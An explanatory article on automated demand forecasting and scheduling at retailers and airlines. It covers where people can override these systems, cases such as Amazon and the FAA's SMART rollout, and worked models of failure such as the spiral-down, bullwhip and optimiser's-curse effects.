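# Automated demand forecasting and scheduling without human override: how it fails and how failures are contained

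## How automated forecasting and scheduling works, and where a person can step in

Automated demand forecasting and scheduling software predicts how much customers will buy, or how many will travel, and turns the prediction into stock orders, prices, timetables and staff rosters. Retailers use it to decide how many units of each product to buy and which warehouse should hold them. Airlines use it to decide how many seats to offer at each fare and which pilots and cabin crew will work each flight. In many of these systems, decisions take effect without anyone approving them, and in some, nobody could change a decision in time.

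Automated forecasting and scheduling runs as a pipeline from data to forecast to decision to execution. The central component is an optimiser, software that picks the order, price or schedule that scores best on a stated objective, such as expected profit, within stated constraints, such as warehouse space or the legal limits on a pilot's working hours. In an override, a person replaces the system's forecast or decision before it takes effect. A system is human-out-of-the-loop when no person can change its decisions before they take effect.

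People want to be able to override the system because they sometimes know things that aren't in the data, for example that a supplier is planning an advertising campaign or that a trade fair has moved to another city. But overrides take staff time, and a person can also replace a good forecast with a worse one, so an operator may have good reasons to restrict them.

### One stock order, from past sales to delivery

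An automated pipeline that orders folding umbrellas for a retailer's warehouse starts from the sales record, which doesn't fully capture what customers wanted. On a day when the umbrellas had run out, it shows no sales, even if many people came looking for one. Forecasters call this missing demand censored, and they try to estimate it first. A forecasting model then combines past sales with the season, the price and the calendar. Its useful output is a range of possible sales for the coming period, with a probability for each, because the optimiser can't weigh the risk of running out from a single best guess.

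The optimiser computes an order quantity from the forecast range of demand, the stock in the warehouse, the stock on its way and the supplier's delivery time. Execution software sends the purchase order. Some weeks later the new sales enter the record, and the calculation runs again.

A person could step in at any of these points by correcting the data, changing the forecast, changing the quantity or holding back the purchase order. Earlier corrections affect more decisions. For example, a buyer who corrects a mistake in the product data may fix every order that depended on it, rather than just one.

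### How much to order

The standard rule for the quantity is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell and cannot sell the leftovers tomorrow. Write *Cu* for the cost of being one unit short, usually the lost profit on a sale, and *Co* for the cost of having one unit too many. One more unit is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling, times *Cu*, exceeds its chance of being left over, times *Co*. The two sides balance at the quantity *q* where

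probability that demand is at most *q* = *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*).

In words, the retailer stocks up to a quantile of demand, and the two costs determine which quantile.

Suppose the shop pays $6 for an umbrella, sells it for $10 and clears leftovers at $5 when the season ends. A missed sale costs $4 and a leftover umbrella costs $1, so the ratio is 4/5 and the shop should order enough to cover demand with 80% probability. If the forecast makes every whole number from 51 to 150 equally likely, the order is 130 and the expected profit is $362. Ordering 100, close to average demand, would reduce the expected profit to $338.75, because the shop would run out more often and lose $4 on each missed sale.

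The rule gives the wrong order when its inputs are wrong. If the forecast is 20 umbrellas too low throughout, the same arithmetic gives an order of 110. The chance of running out doubles from 20% to 40%, although expected profit falls by only about 3%. If somebody enters the clearance price as $2 instead of $5, the ratio drops to one half and the order to 100. In both cases the calculation still returns a plausible number, and the loss on one product in one season is small enough to be mistaken for bad luck.

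The width of the forecast range matters too. Olavson, in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, describes how a Google team tried to take people out of forecasting demand for server parts. Because a shortage of parts cost more than an excess, the team planned to a high quantile of demand, as the newsvendor reasoning recommends. But product launches and changes of machine design had caused sudden jumps in past demand, and a model based only on that history had to treat such jumps as possible at any time. The resulting range was so wide that meeting the delivery targets would have required three times the existing safety stock, and Google never used the plan. The internal customers had often known when the jumps were coming, and a process that compared their forecasts with the statistical ones cut safety stock to 0.6 times the original level. These figures come from one company, and the figure for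 the fully automatic version is only a projection, but they indicate how much extra stock a forecast can require when it leaves out what people know.

Olavson sees no time for human review of forecasts that update at least daily. But Google plans data-centre capacity years ahead and mistakes are expensive, so hours of human attention are worthwhile there. On this view, where a person should step in depends on how much money is at stake in a forecast and how long it stands before the next one replaces it.

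### The same chain at an airline

An airline runs several linked pipelines. Planners first fix the flight schedule and assign aircraft to it, which sets the number of seats on each departure. Revenue management then decides which fares to offer for those seats as the departure date approaches. Crew planning assigns pilots and cabin crew, and crew recovery reassigns them on the day when delays and cancellations disrupt the plan.

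Researchers have looked most closely at the division of labour in the revenue management step. *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems* (Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar, 2020) is a study of one large, unnamed airline while it replaced its software. One researcher worked there as an analyst for three months and then spent over a year in the IT department. The team also interviewed four analysts and read internal documents. The airline's system controls the ticket offers for more than 6,000 departures a day.

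An airline's product is a booking class, a seat with a particular fare and conditions. The software estimates how many customers will want each class on each route, including those missing from the sales record because the class they wanted was not on sale. It uses the forecast to compute a bid price for each flight, the amount the airline should expect to give up by selling one more seat now instead of keeping it for a later customer. It also adjusts each fare downwards to allow for customers who would have paid more but switch to a cheaper class when they see one. A class is on sale only while its adjusted fare exceeds the bid price. With a bid price of $180, for instance, a class with an adjusted fare of $220 stays open and one at $150 closes. If the forecast rises, so does the bid price, and cheap classes disappear from the website without anyone intervening.

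| Step | What the software does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Supports the analysts with data | Define booking classes and enter fares |
| Forecast | Estimates demand, customers' choices and cancellations | Adjust each estimate; pick a similar route as a starting point for a new one |
| Offer optimisation | Computes bid prices, adjusted fares and overbooking limits | Change any of them, or set upper and lower limits |
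| Inventory | Opens and closes booking classes | Open or close classes themselves |
| Reporting | Records offers and bookings | Exclude misleading data, such as sales during a strike |

Analysts at this airline can overwrite every automated result, and the new software did not reduce the number of analysts. But the forecasting specialists told Schütze and colleagues that they found it hard to judge whether a forecast was right and how the system would react if they changed it. They could not check afterwards either, because nobody observes the bookings that would have come in without the change. Under the old organisation, the analysts who adjusted forecasts worked in a different department from those who controlled the seats on sale, and the controllers had no access to the detailed forecasts. A controller who saw odd prices had to alert a forecaster, who did not always understand the controller's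 parameters.

Crew recovery is harder to correct piecemeal, because each decision depends on several others. A buyer can change the umbrella order without changing the order for gloves, but an airline controller who moves one crew may leave that crew's next flight without a crew. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) describes a typical case. An aircraft arrives late, and controllers find another one for its next flight. Crew control must check that the crew is qualified for the replacement and that the new assignment respects the rules on working time. Dispatchers must assess the flight with the new aircraft in the current weather, and ground staff need to know which aircraft to prepare and when. If the crew turns out to be unavailable, controllers have to reconsider the choice of aircraft, and if conditions change during the checks, the checks start again.

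### Degrees of human involvement

Operators place people in these pipelines in four main ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must approve every decision, nothing happens until that person acts, so an absent approver causes delay. With exception review, the software sends a person only the decisions it flags as unusual and lets the rest through. A mistake it doesn't flag therefore goes ahead, so the protection depends on the flagging rule. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Expands AI Supply Chain Push with Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a current example, the planning agents that Amazon's cloud business sells to other companies. These agents monitor stock levels, look for the causes of deviations and rank the most critical problems for human review.

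In the third arrangement, a person watches the system and can stop or change it. Decisions go ahead by default, so the person can correct only the problems they notice. The airline analysts work largely like this, although they also intervene in advance when they know of a holiday or a trade fair. Under full automation, no one is involved in individual decisions. People still choose the objective, maintain the data and read the results, but by the time they see a bad order, the supplier has already received it.

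One company can use all four arrangements at once. It may reorder socks automatically, for example, while a committee approves each new warehouse. An arrangement can also differ in practice from its label. An approver who has two seconds per decision is close to the fully automated end of the scale.

### Three ways an override can be missing

An operator may lack a working override for one of three reasons, and they call for different repairs.

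First, the override may be forbidden. A person sees the mistake and could correct it, but company policy, or software without an edit button, prevents it. The ban may also be partial, so that a manager must justify each change or get a senior colleague's consent. Permission is easy to restore, since the company only has to change its rule. Whether restoring it would improve the results depends on whether the people who want to intervene are right more often than the software.

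Even people who are allowed to override a system sometimes can't, because there is too little time or there are too many decisions. Amazon says its supply chain systems help forecast demand for more than 400 million products each day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each forecast would check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all daily would take nearly 139,000 reviewers. Scot Hamilton, Amazon's head of delivery routing technology, says that delivery routes, too, now involve too many on-the-spot choices to make manually. Airlines have the same problem with seats. If the carrier that Schütze and colleagues studied opens its flights for sale about a year ahead, as large airlines commonly do, it has some two million future departures on sale at any moment, each with several booking classes. Lifting a ban on overrides would change little in these cases unless the operator also slowed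 the decisions down or found a reliable way to pick out the few that deserve attention.

The remaining possibility is that the manual fallback, meaning the people and procedures that do the work by hand when the software stops, is too small. An operator may be free to switch its system off, and have plenty of warning that it should, but still have too few trained people to do the work afterwards. Southwest Airlines had this problem in December 2022, when its crew software could not keep up with a winter storm's cancellations and staff had to rebuild crew assignments by hand. Revenue management has the same weakness in principle. Schütze and colleagues consider a fully manual version inconceivable because the decisions are so many and so frequent. A fallback that is too small is slow to fix, because hiring and training take months and people who never practise the work lose the skill.

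A shortage of time and a shortage of fallback capacity are easy to confuse because both look like overworked staff. When staff are short of time, the software is still running and issuing wrong decisions as they try to catch them. A shortage of fallback capacity appears after the software has stopped, when flights or deliveries wait for somebody to make the decisions. A safeguard against one shortage can make the other worse. For example, an automatic halt stops the wrong decisions but shifts the whole workload to the fallback.

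### How far operators have removed people

Amazon's retail business removed the human override gradually. In 2012 its senior managers began to ask whether vendor managers, the staff who decided how much of a brand's goods to buy and negotiated the price, needed to do this work themselves. *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt in TheWrap from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes the change. Amazon had 20 million products, and Ralf Herbrich, who joined as director of machine learning in November 2012, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products that sold in volume but failed on those that sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what had happened under human buyers.

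The forecasts first appeared in the vendor managers' ordering tools as advice. In 2015 the programme was named "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set targets for the share of retail staff's actions that should be automated. They discouraged manual changes, some of which now needed a category manager's approval. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (June 2018) describes the same shift from the employees' side. At first, a manager who heard from a brand about a coming marketing campaign could simply raise the order. Later, anyone overriding the software had to justify it, and the pressure to automate made people reluctant to try.

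Employees could therefore still override the software, but doing so had become difficult. Employees told Bloomberg that the company discouraged changes because the software had proved accurate, and the former vendor manager Elaine Kwon called it "a better model". That may well be true, but it is testimony from current and former staff, and neither account includes a measured comparison of orders with and without human changes. Amazon (2020) said the purpose was to automate tasks so that the company could move people to building new products.

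Herbrich told Kantrowitz, in a passage that TheWrap also published, that the remaining vendor managers moved from setting the system's outputs, the number of units to buy, to correcting its inputs. When the system failed to produce forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks, Herbrich ordered a review and found 58,000 colour categories in the product data, many of them misspellings or variant spellings. Standardising the colours fixed the problem, which correcting individual sock orders would not have done. That is a fair argument for having people correct inputs. But someone first had to notice that the socks were missing, and each vendor manager was now responsible for far more products. Herbrich said a manager handled a few hundred products twenty years earlier and 10,000 to 100,000 at the time of the interview, though an Amazon spokesperson said these figures were only an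 example.

In later statements, Amazon still describes the arrangement as automatic. Its research site, Amazon Science, carries a conference talk by two of the company's supply chain executives on a "hands-off-the-wheel" system that decides what to buy, how much to buy and where to put it. The site also says the supply chain systems have "end-to-end responsibility" for running the store's supply chain, from demand forecasts and stock levels to markdowns. In an interview with Inside Retail (2025), Abishek Gupta, a director in the division, described a model that forecasts demand for more than 400 million items, and one of its failures. Forecast errors for clear backpacks kept appearing around the United States because the model had not accounted for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, where fans needed bags that stadiums would allow. A buyer who followed pop music might have made the connection, but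 only if they were looking at clear backpacks. Gupta did not say how often staff still change an order by hand, so the current strength of the override at Amazon is uncertain. Alibaba also automates at this scale. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that by October 2025 an algorithm managed restocking for every product the company sold on its own consumer platform.

Aviation has kept people closer to the decision. After the formal interviews for their revenue management study, Schütze and colleagues heard from experts in the field who believed that updated software would eventually reduce analysts' interventions. The researchers doubted this, because companies employ analysts mainly on the assumption that the software has faults, and analysts have become skilled at pointing them out. The researchers had no counts of interventions to test either view, and their evidence comes from a single airline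 and is more than six years old. However, they noted that the software vendors sell similar designs to other airlines, with the same points where analysts can intervene.

Newer products for crew planning also leave the final choice to staff. Jeppesen ForeFlight, an aviation software company, presented the first AI agents for its Airflow platform in October 2026. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) describes one agent that helps crew members exchange trips, another that helps planners build crew schedules, and a third that evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or crew becomes unavailable. Each gives a recommendation with its reasoning, and people remain responsible for acting on it. The company was still looking for airlines to take part in a development phase, with a broader release expected in early 2027, so the agents have no operating record yet.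 Its chief executive, Brad Surak, said each operator could adopt the platform at its own "level of automation", so an airline could presumably ask for less human involvement later.

The largest recent deployment is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded nationwide on November 10, 2026. It forecasts air traffic instead of customer demand but follows the same steps. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, the software uses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict traffic flows and conflicts before flights depart, and updates its planning recommendations through the day. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility had a unified view of the entire national airspace, and that small changes to schedules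 and routes could prevent congestion.

Forecasts from the FAA's SMART system pass through several people before they affect a flight. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, report that a team near Washington analyses the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to air traffic controllers for consideration. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that built the software, says the human operator makes the decision. Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official, warned against trusting the system before it has repeatedly proved reliable, and wanted a way to verify its output before wrong information reached controllers. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of 10 minutes each.

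Three days after the national rollout, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that 24 House Democrats still wrote to the agency on November 24 to ask how it had validated the software and what would keep air traffic control running if SMART went down. The second question is about the manual fallback, which a controller's right to refuse a recommendation does not provide.

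## Mathematical models of how an unattended pipeline goes wrong

Operations researchers have used small mathematical models to show how a pipeline can lose money steadily even when its forecasting method is sound, its arithmetic is correct and no program has crashed. In one model, forecasts are based on sales data that the pipeline's own decisions have shaped, and a flight's revenue falls to its minimum. In another, an ordering rule turns a small change in demand into a large change in orders. In a third, the optimiser tends to pick the option whose value it has overestimated.

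With models like these, researchers can prove that a loss follows from stated assumptions and identify which assumption causes it. They need company data to find out how often real companies meet those assumptions. The models also leave out staff who might notice the problem, so they describe a pipeline without human override more accurately than one that attentive staff can correct.

### The spiral-down effect

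Airlines hold back some seats for customers who book late and pay more, and the number of seats held back is the protection level. For a flight with two fares, the standard way to set it is Littlewood's rule of 1972, which applies the newsvendor reasoning to seats. Protecting one seat too few costs the difference between the high fare *f1* and the low fare *f2*, and protecting one too many costs *f2*, so the rule sets the protection level *y* where

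probability that high-fare demand is at most *y* = 1 − *f2*/*f1*.

With fares of $400 and $200 the right-hand side is one half, so the airline should protect the median of high-fare demand.

Littlewood's rule is correct if every customer wants only one of the two fares and the low-fare customers all book first. Many travellers, however, will pay the high fare only if the low one is unavailable. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) analyses an airline that applies the rule to such travellers and updates its forecast after every flight. A later journal article with the same title (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue decline together.

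In an example with fixed demand, each flight has 100 seats and 90 customers, who all buy the $200 fare if it is open and the $400 fare otherwise. The software uses the number of $400 tickets sold on the last flight as its forecast of $400 demand on the next. Because this forecast is a single number, Littlewood's rule protects exactly that many seats for the $400 fare. On the first flight, the airline protects 60 seats, so it sells 40 tickets at $200 and the remaining 50 customers pay $400.

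| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $200 | Sold at $400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $22,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 0 | $18,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | $18,000 |

The aircraft has ten more seats than customers, and on each of the first six flights the ten empty seats are all protected ones. High-fare sales therefore fall ten short of the protection level each time, and the software lowers its forecast to match. The airline could have earned $36,000 by never opening the $200 fare. But even if it had started that way, with all 100 seats protected, the same decline would have followed because only 90 would have sold at the high fare.

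On each of the first six flights, the forecast is too high by ten. From the seventh flight on, it correctly predicts no high-fare sales, so the error is zero. Anyone who judged the software by its forecast accuracy would conclude that it had improved, even though revenue is at its lowest. A tracking signal, which accumulates forecast errors to detect lasting bias, would detect the run of errors on the first six flights, but there would be no new errors to detect after that.

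More complete data wouldn't help this airline either, because it turned no customer away and its sales record is already complete. In *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a master's thesis that works through the fixed-demand case, Eijken (2009) points to two causes that must occur together: a wrong assumption about customers and repeated updating from the results. Whether the protection level rises or falls also depends on the number of customers. With 110 customers instead of 90, and a record that includes those who found no seat, it would rise by ten seats a flight until every passenger paid $400. With 100 customers, it wouldn't move.

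A more cautious forecast slows the decline without preventing it. Eijken modeled a flight with 60 seats, 50 flexible customers and fares of $400 and $100, and set the protection level from all past flights instead of only the last one. The airline started with the best possible protection level and earned $20,000. By flight 257 revenue had fallen to $5,000, which would take less than nine months for a daily flight and about five years for a weekly one. Protection reached zero on flight 1,025. Revenue was flat for long periods, staying at exactly $8,000 from flight 65 to flight 256, so an analyst who compared one month with the next would usually see a stable business.

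Random demand can lead to the same result. In a simulation, Kleywegt and colleagues gave a 100-seat flight about 50 customers who would buy only the cheap ticket, then about 50 flexible ones, then about 50 who would buy only the expensive ticket. The cheap fare was 70% of the expensive one, and the best policy was to protect 95 seats for the expensive fare. An airline that never updated its original, slightly wrong model would have protected 70, which is mediocre. When the simulated airline started at 100 and learned from its sales, the protection level fell towards zero, the worst possible value, at which it sells nearly every seat at the low fare and earns over a quarter less than it could. This happens because the customers who insist on the expensive ticket book last, and on a full flight they can't buy more seats than the airline has kept for them. A weak day therefore lowers the airline's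 estimate of demand for that ticket, but a strong day can hardly raise it.

Airlines used to separate the two groups of customers by attaching conditions to cheap tickets. A traveller had to book well ahead or stay over a Saturday night, which many business travellers couldn't do, so the assumption behind Littlewood's rule was roughly true. Lecture slides from MIT explain how the spiral begins when an airline drops these conditions, and put revenue losses under traditional revenue management models at up to 45%.

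Newer software, including that used by the airline Schütze and colleagues studied, is designed to account for the switching. Eijken simulated an earlier correction of this kind and found that it weakened the spiral but didn't eliminate it. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand*, a 2025 paper in French, still describes the effect as one of the drawbacks of assuming that fare classes are independent. None of these works reports how many airlines have lost money in this way. They would be hard to count, because once the spiral is complete, an airline has accurate forecasts and no record of what its customers would have paid.

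### Demand that never reaches the sales record

A retailer can get into a similar decline through censored demand. Its software sees

recorded sales = the smaller of demand and stock.

Suppose customers want 80, 100 and 150 umbrellas in three successive weeks, and this pattern repeats. A shop that stocks 100 a week sells 80, 100 and 100. Its sales average 93 a week, although demand averages 110. If the shop resets its weekly stock every three weeks to the average of the last three weeks' sales, it stocks 93 a week for the next three weeks, then 89, then 86, and gradually approaches 80. At 80, it sells out every week and its forecast matches its sales exactly, while an average of 30 customers a week leave without an umbrella.

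Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, measured the effect in a simulated store that restocks every morning and loses any sale it can't fill. They first ran the store for a year with exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that gives recent sales more weight than old ones. The store aimed to have enough stock on 80% of days, but it had enough on only 50.9% and lost 3,522 sales. A second version of the method treated sales on a sold-out day as a minimum for that day's demand. With this version, the store had enough stock on 75.1% of days and lost 639 sales. A third version also used the hour at which stock ran out. It reduced lost sales to 393 and left less unsold stock than the second version, though the store had enough stock on slightly fewer days (72.8%).

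The damage depended heavily on the target. With a target of 99%, the uncorrected method still reached 97.4%, because a store that rarely runs out sees nearly all its demand. A store that keeps stock low to save money loses some of the information it needs to decide how low to go. This is a real danger for the umbrella shop in the previous section, which should aim for 80%, but much less of one for a retailer of emergency medicines with a very high target.

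Pedregal and Trapero call the collapse in the uncorrected store unrealistic, because any inventory manager would adjust the forecasts by judgement before it became that severe. That is reasonable for an ordinary store, but not for a retailer that forbids such adjustments or has so many products that nobody looks at this one. The study also uses simulated demand, and the researchers ask for tests on real data from different industries. Their results show that ignoring sold-out days is enough to cause a collapse, and that a known statistical correction removes most of it.

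### Why retraining can settle on a bad result

Engineers usually respond to bad forecasts by retraining the model on newer data. This works well against drift, where conditions have changed for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, but it continues the feedback loop when the forecasts themselves have changed the data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Write θ for the settings of a forecasting model and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once a company acts on that model. Retraining then follows the rule

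next θ = the settings with the smallest average error on *D*(current θ).

A model is stable when retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

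A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In an example from the paper, the chance of an outcome depends partly on a fixed bias of strength μ and partly on the forecast, whose influence has strength ε. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the forecast with the smallest error, counting its own effect on the outcome, is μ/(1 − 2ε). If both strengths are 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, although 0.33 would give a smaller error.

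On the 90-customer flight, a forecast of zero high-fare sales is stable and has the smallest possible error, so retraining has reached the mathematically guaranteed result. The airline is still losing half its possible revenue because the error that retraining minimises doesn't include revenue, so better convergence wouldn't help.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that a suitably regularised form of retraining converges even when the model's influence on the data is very large, provided that the data also contain a stable signal. On the example flight, customers who will buy only the $400 ticket provide something similar. If 20 of the 90 customers are like this and book last, protection stops falling at 20 seats. The other 70 customers pay $200, and revenue settles at $22,000, which is still $14,000 less than the airline could earn.

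### The bullwhip effect

Automatic ordering can also amplify ordinary week-to-week variation in demand. For example, a shop might order once a week, aim to hold enough stock to cover expected demand during the delivery time of *L* weeks, and estimate weekly demand by averaging the last *p* weeks. After a busy week, the shop orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra because the higher average raises its target stock. When the busy week drops out of the average *p* weeks later, the target falls and the shop orders less than it sells.

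The factory sees larger swings than the shop does, and its own suppliers see larger ones still. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, derived a lower bound on it. If demand in one week tells nothing about demand in the next,

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

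The formula follows from the ordering rule. One extra sale raises the average by 1/*p* and the target stock by *L*/*p*. The order is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest week's demand, minus *L*/*p* times the demand *p* weeks earlier. The variances of independent weeks add, with each factor squared, so the ratio is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)², which multiplies out to the right-hand side. The expression is a minimum because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors adds further variation.

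With a delivery time of two weeks and a four-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the shop buys from a wholesaler that uses the same rule and sees only the shop's orders, the two ratios multiply, and the wholesaler's orders have at least 6.25 times the variance of customer demand. Measured in units of product, the typical swing in the wholesaler's orders is at least 2.5 times the swing in customer demand. This amplification can start with one busy week, when customers who normally buy 100 units buy 140.

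| | Ordinary week | Busy week | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 40 |

Demand rises by 40 units for one week. The manufacturer receives an order for 90 extra units, and a month later an order for 60 fewer than usual. If it mistakes the first order for lasting growth, it may hire staff just before demand for its product drops.

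Averaging over 12 weeks instead of four lowers the amplification ratio to 1.39 for the shop and 1.93 for the wholesaler, but both then react more slowly to real changes in demand. Sharing the shop's sales data with the wholesaler lowers the bound for the second stage from 6.25 to 5, since the bound then depends on the combined delivery time of four weeks. Most of the amplification remains even when both have the same information, because it comes from the ordering rule and the wait for deliveries.

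This simplified model covers a single product with a constant delivery time and assumes that the shop can return surplus stock at no cost, which matters when the formula produces a negative order. It also assumes that true average demand never changes, so the shop would do better to ignore every fluctuation and order 100 units a week. The software can't determine that from a few weeks of sales, but a manager who knows that a street festival caused the busy week could leave the forecast unchanged.

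Unlike the spiral-down effect, the bullwhip effect has been measured in a large study of company data. Bray and Mendelson examined 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008 and found that about two-thirds bought from their suppliers more variably than they sold to their customers. The amplification averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand, with a median of 6.7%. The effect is common, but in these data it is far milder than the 150% in the worked example. Quarterly figures for a whole company smooth out much of the variation in weekly orders for one product, and about a third of the companies didn't amplify at all. The study doesn't separate automatic orders from those that people placed, so it can't show whether automation reduces or worsens the effect.

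### The optimiser's curse

The optimiser adds an error of its own, even when its inputs are right on average. Each value that it compares is an estimate, equal to the true value plus an error. If the errors differ between options, the one that comes out on top is likely to be a good option that also had a lucky error. Hence

expected value of (estimate for the chosen option − its true value) ≥ 0,

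with a strict inequality whenever the errors can affect the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the disappointment occurs even if every single estimate is unbiased, since the act of choosing introduces the bias.

Suppose an airline's software compares ten crew schedules, each of which would actually cost $1 million a month. Its cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $50,000. On average, the lowest estimate will be about $923,000. The airline adopts that schedule, budgets for a saving of $77,000, and spends $1 million. If the software searches 1,000 schedules instead of ten, the lowest estimate averages about $838,000, so the predicted saving grows to $162,000, but the airline still spends $1 million.

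The example exaggerates the problem because real schedules differ in cost, and when they differ a lot, the software picks the best one despite its errors. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced the figures from one of their simulations but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. If the software underestimates fuel costs by the same amount for all ten schedules, the budget will be wrong, but the error won't affect which schedule it picks.

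Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average of all the options. In the simplest case,

corrected estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average),

where *w* is the variance of the true costs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true costs vary as much as the errors do, *w* is one half, and an estimate of $900,000 against an average of $1 million becomes $950,000. In the example above, where the true costs are all the same, *w* is zero and the corrected estimate is $1 million for every schedule.

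If all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged. The airline picks the same schedule but expects less of it, which helps it decide how large a reserve to keep. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. A retailer choosing products to stock would be more cautious about a new item with three promising weeks of sales than about an established item with three good years.

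### How delays spread when a schedule has no slack

An error in scheduling one flight can delay other flights. Ten spare minutes between two flights cost money every day but help only when the first flight is late. Software that plans with a single predicted duration for each flight assigns no value to this slack, so it removes as much as the rules allow. The result is worse than cutting slack at random, because the connections that look safest to tighten include many where the software has underestimated how long the flight takes. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

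A flight needs both its aircraft and its crew, so its departure delay is the largest of these three numbers:

- the aircraft's arrival delay minus the aircraft's slack,
- the crew's arrival delay minus the crew's slack,
- zero.

Suppose a flight arrives 45 minutes late and every connection has ten minutes of slack. If the crew stays with the aircraft all day, the next flight leaves 35 minutes late, and the ones after it 25, 15 and 5 minutes late. The five flights, including the first, are late by a total of 125 minutes. But crews often change aircraft. If the aircraft goes on to one flight and the crew to another, two flights leave 35 minutes late. If the crews of those two flights also change aircraft, four flights leave 25 minutes late, and so on.

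| Slack per connection | Crew stays with its aircraft | Crew and aircraft separate after every flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 late flights, 125 minutes in total | 31 late flights, 415 minutes in total |
| 20 minutes | 3 late flights, 75 minutes in total | 7 late flights, 115 minutes in total |

Doubling the slack cuts the total delay by 40% in the first arrangement and by more than 70% in the second. Most of the benefit comes from flights after the next one, so a planner who looked at each connection separately would miss it and see only that ten more minutes of slack save the next flight ten minutes.

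The right-hand column is a worst case that assumes nobody intervenes. Real crews don't change aircraft after every flight, two delays may affect the same departure, and airlines keep some reserve crews. Crew recovery can stop delays from spreading, but each replacement aircraft or crew needs the linked checks described in the previous section. In the worst case, the number of flights that need attention doubles with each round of departures, without a matching increase in controllers. A tight schedule therefore adds manual work fastest on the days when controllers have the least time for it. Delays can also lead to cancellations, since a crew can't take a flight that would exceed its legal working time.

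### Overrides change the data too

Letting a person override the pipeline doesn't necessarily break the feedback loop, because the resulting sales enter the record like any others. On the 90-customer flight, suppose protection has fallen to zero and an analyst sets it back to 60 seats for one departure. Fifty customers pay $400, and revenue rises from $18,000 to $28,000. The software records 50 high-fare sales and protects 50 seats on the next flight, then 40 on the one after, and continues downward. Over the four flights after the override, the airline earns $20,000 more than it would have without it. Two-thirds of the $30,000 total gain therefore comes from the override's effect on the sales data. The gain then runs out because the assumption about customers is still wrong.

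A mistaken override affects later flights in the same way. If an analyst on the first flight worries about empty seats and protects 20 seats instead of 60, the airline loses $8,000 on that flight and another $20,000 on the next four, compared with leaving the software alone. Comparing revenue only on the day of the override would leave out most of the gain from a correct override and most of the loss from a mistaken one.

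Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang have analysed this problem for prices. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises their paper, which considers an algorithm that recommends prices and a manager who may accept or replace them. A manager's override changes the demand data that the algorithm uses to update its later recommendations. Together they can outperform either alone, but only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to give it new information and is not so biased that it cancels the algorithm's advantage. Early overrides are valuable mainly because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones mainly when they correct its errors.

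Part of the reason is that an algorithm can't learn how customers respond to prices it never tries. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* studies hotels whose managers could ignore the software's recommended prices and often took some time to act on them. The researchers used these delays to separate price changes from changes in demand, which let them estimate how strongly guests responded to price. A fully automatic system that applied every recommendation immediately would not have produced these delays.

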